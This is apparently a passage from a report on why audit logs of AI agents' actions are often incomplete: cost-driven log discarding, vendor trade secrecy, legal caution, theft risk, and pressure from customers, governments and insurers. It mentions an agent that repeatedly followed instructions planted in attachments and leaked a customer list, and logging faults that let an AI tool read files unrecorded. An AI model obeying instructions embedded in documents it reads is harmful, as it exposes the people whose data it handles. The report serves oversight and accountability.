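Many companies already discard most of their logs. In June, Dynatrace (2026), which sells log-management software, published a survey of 450 senior leaders at companies with annual revenue of at least $750 million. About half reported dropping or never collecting some of their logs, and these companies excluded an average of 86%. Dynatrace applies the 86% to organisations in general in one summary, but limits it to that half in its fuller description. If the other half kept everything, the average across all companies would be about 43%.

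In Dynatrace's *How AI workloads are changing what logs must deliver*, respondents estimated that their companies spent nearly $2.5 million a year on logging. They also reported that AI workloads had increased log volume by an average of 93% in twelve months. At a fixed price per gigabyte, a company with 93% more logs and the same budget could afford to keep only about 52% of them. 67% of respondents thought their existing log tools cost more than they were worth.

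Dynatrace has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the kind of product it presents as the solution. The figures are managers' estimates, not measurements. The survey also covers logs of every kind, and much of what companies discard may be repetitive debugging output that investigators would not need. It therefore shows that large companies discard logs to save money, but not how often they discard records of an agent's actions.

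The people who decide which logs to discard may not know what an investigator needs. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* points out that log storage is usually managed by engineering or cost-control teams, which have spending targets to meet. The security team may not learn that records were discarded until it looks for them. Even a careful engineer can meet a target by removing a million similar-looking entries, some of which another team needs for an investigation months later.

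How a company reduces its logs can matter more than how much it removes. If the company in the invoice example kept a random 14% of its events, it would have about a 0.3% chance of keeping the records of all three relevant actions and a 64% chance of keeping none of them. If it kept a random 14% of sessions instead, it would have a 14% chance of keeping all three. If it kept every tool call and removed only debugging messages, it would always keep all three. The storage bill could be similar in each case.

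### Trade secrets

Vendors may also withhold records to avoid revealing how their products work. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report containing over 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 excerpts for intellectual-property reasons, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some numbers and part of one agent's name for the same reason.

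The concern is plausible, because a competitor could study a model's raw reasoning for clues to its training or use the text to train another model. But the limit applied only to publication, since the reviewers could read the raw reasoning. This case is therefore evidence that trade secrecy restricts what the public can check, but it doesn't show that secrecy restricts what OpenAI records.

Even so, a paraphrase is weaker evidence than the original words, because readers can't compare the reasoning with a planted sentence and have to trust whoever wrote the paraphrase.

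An ordinary customer usually gets less than the reviewers did. Anthropic's transcripts of local sessions omit the written reasoning, the system prompt, and the tool definitions. The last two are normally sent with each request to the model, so Anthropic could presumably include them. It may want to keep them from competitors, or it may leave them out because they are long and rarely change. The second explanation would be more convincing if customers could retrieve one dated copy of each version, which would take up little space and show an investigator which instructions were in force.

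### Logs as legal evidence and as a target for thieves

Opponents in court can use a company's logs against it. Suppose a customer on the leaked list sues the clerk's employer. A full log might show that the same agent had followed instructions in attachments three times before and that nobody had acted on the warnings. With only metadata, the customer would find it harder to prove that the company should have known of the risk.

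A company can be penalized for deleting logs once it expects a lawsuit, but if it never recorded the agent's reasoning, it has nothing to preserve. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to record less from the start. It is hard to know how often this happens, because such advice would normally be confidential.

Legal caution can affect what outsiders learn after an incident. In September 2023, Microsoft published a likely explanation for the theft of its signing key, saying that the key had been in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft later realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. When the Cyber Safety Review Board asked about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose information protected by attorney-client privilege. It corrected the explanation in March 2024. The dispute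 was about a public statement, not a log, but customers had a mistaken account of the breach for more than six months.

Missing logs can also increase a company's legal exposure. If the clerk's employer can show that the agent opened only one customer file, it may need to notify only the people in that file. Without that evidence, it may have to notify everyone whose data the agent could have reached. A company that expects incidents to be rare may still decide it has more to lose by keeping detailed logs, because it bears the cost and risk of storing them every day.

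Full logs could also be stolen. At 10,000 tasks a day, 30 days of full logs would hold text from 300,000 tasks, including contracts, customer lists and any passwords the agents read. An intruder who reached the logs would not need to search the company's other systems. Metadata can be sensitive too. Cowork's events include folder paths even with content capture off, and a folder name could reveal a planned merger or redundancy. Anthropic advises customers to filter or redact the paths in their own log systems if this is a problem.

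Companies can keep the records and protect them, but some protections make investigations less convenient. For example, Claude Enterprise customers can encrypt their data with a key they control, but the button for exporting audit logs then stops working, and they have to retrieve the same events through the Compliance API.

### Pressure for deeper logs

Large customers have the most direct influence, because some of them cannot use an agent without a record of its work. Hadrius, one of the products that Anthropic lists for its Compliance API, archives Claude conversations for US investment advisers and broker-dealers, which the law requires to keep records. Anthropic would find it harder to sell to such firms without an API that supplies those conversations. OpenAI has 13 similar integrations for legal discovery and data protection.

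The companies behind these products also have a reason to ask for more data, since they can analyse only what the API provides. One of them is Microsoft, whose Purview software can import records of Claude use. Microsoft now earns money from auditing its competitors' products as well as from selling its own.

Governments can use their buying power to press vendors for better logs. US government memorandum M-21-31 sets logging requirements for federal agencies, which they cannot meet if their software vendors do not supply the logs. CISA said that Microsoft's expanded logs would help agencies comply. Its guidance, which is not legally binding, also asks all technology vendors to provide high-quality audit logs without extra charges or configuration. Microsoft extended the free logs to commercial customers too, so pressure from government buyers can benefit companies with much less bargaining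 power.

Current agent platforms do only moderately well by that standard. Microsoft's Copilot records have faults but meet both parts of it. Cowork's OTel events come at no extra charge but need configuration. OpenAI's compliance logs require a larger plan, and the customer must download them within 30 days. Legal logging requirements will add pressure in the EU from December 2027, but only for high-risk uses.

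Insurers could also press companies to log more. An insurer that covers data breaches has good reason to ask, before setting a premium, how a company records its agents' actions, because poor records make a claim harder to assess. Insurers are more likely to change what platforms log if many customers face the same demand.

Competition has probably encouraged vendors to match one another's enterprise features. On smaller plans, however, Anthropic and OpenAI have matched each other's prices to the dollar, but neither includes its compliance records. Small customers may not ask for audit logs when they choose a product, and they are unlikely to notice that these records are missing until they need to investigate something.

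### Gaps with other causes

Some gaps affect even the customers who pay the most, so pricing cannot explain them. Until August 2026, a company on Claude Enterprise could not retrieve Cowork sessions through the Compliance API at any price. The gradual additions that followed look much more like a product developing faster than its logging than a plan to sell the missing records. But Anthropic chose to release Cowork and leave it on by default before the logging was ready, which was a commercial decision about what to build first.

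Copilot's records also show signs of being unfinished. Microsoft defines a field for the size of each message but notes that it is "currently not used." Microsoft had no licence fees to gain from the faults that let Copilot read files without logging them, because it already included the affected records at no extra charge. Its decision not to tell customers about the logging fault is harder to excuse on technical grounds. Pistachio argues that organisations subject to US health-privacy law needed to know the log could be wrong, because they may rely on it to meet their legal duties.

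Privacy is the best explanation for Cowork's switch to sending only metadata by default. The switch reduced the risk that a company would collect its employees' prompts without having decided to. It did not raise revenue, since Anthropic does not charge extra for content capture, or protect a trade secret, since the text goes to the customer's own system.

Microsoft's own investigation in 2023 shows that a vendor can lack the records investigators need, rather than merely refuse to share them. After the State Department's warning, Microsoft developed 46 hypotheses about how the intruders had obtained the signing key. It controlled the systems involved and had a strong incentive to find the answer, but it did not have the logs to show how or when the key was stolen. The Cyber Safety Review Board blamed a corporate culture that gave too little priority to security investment.
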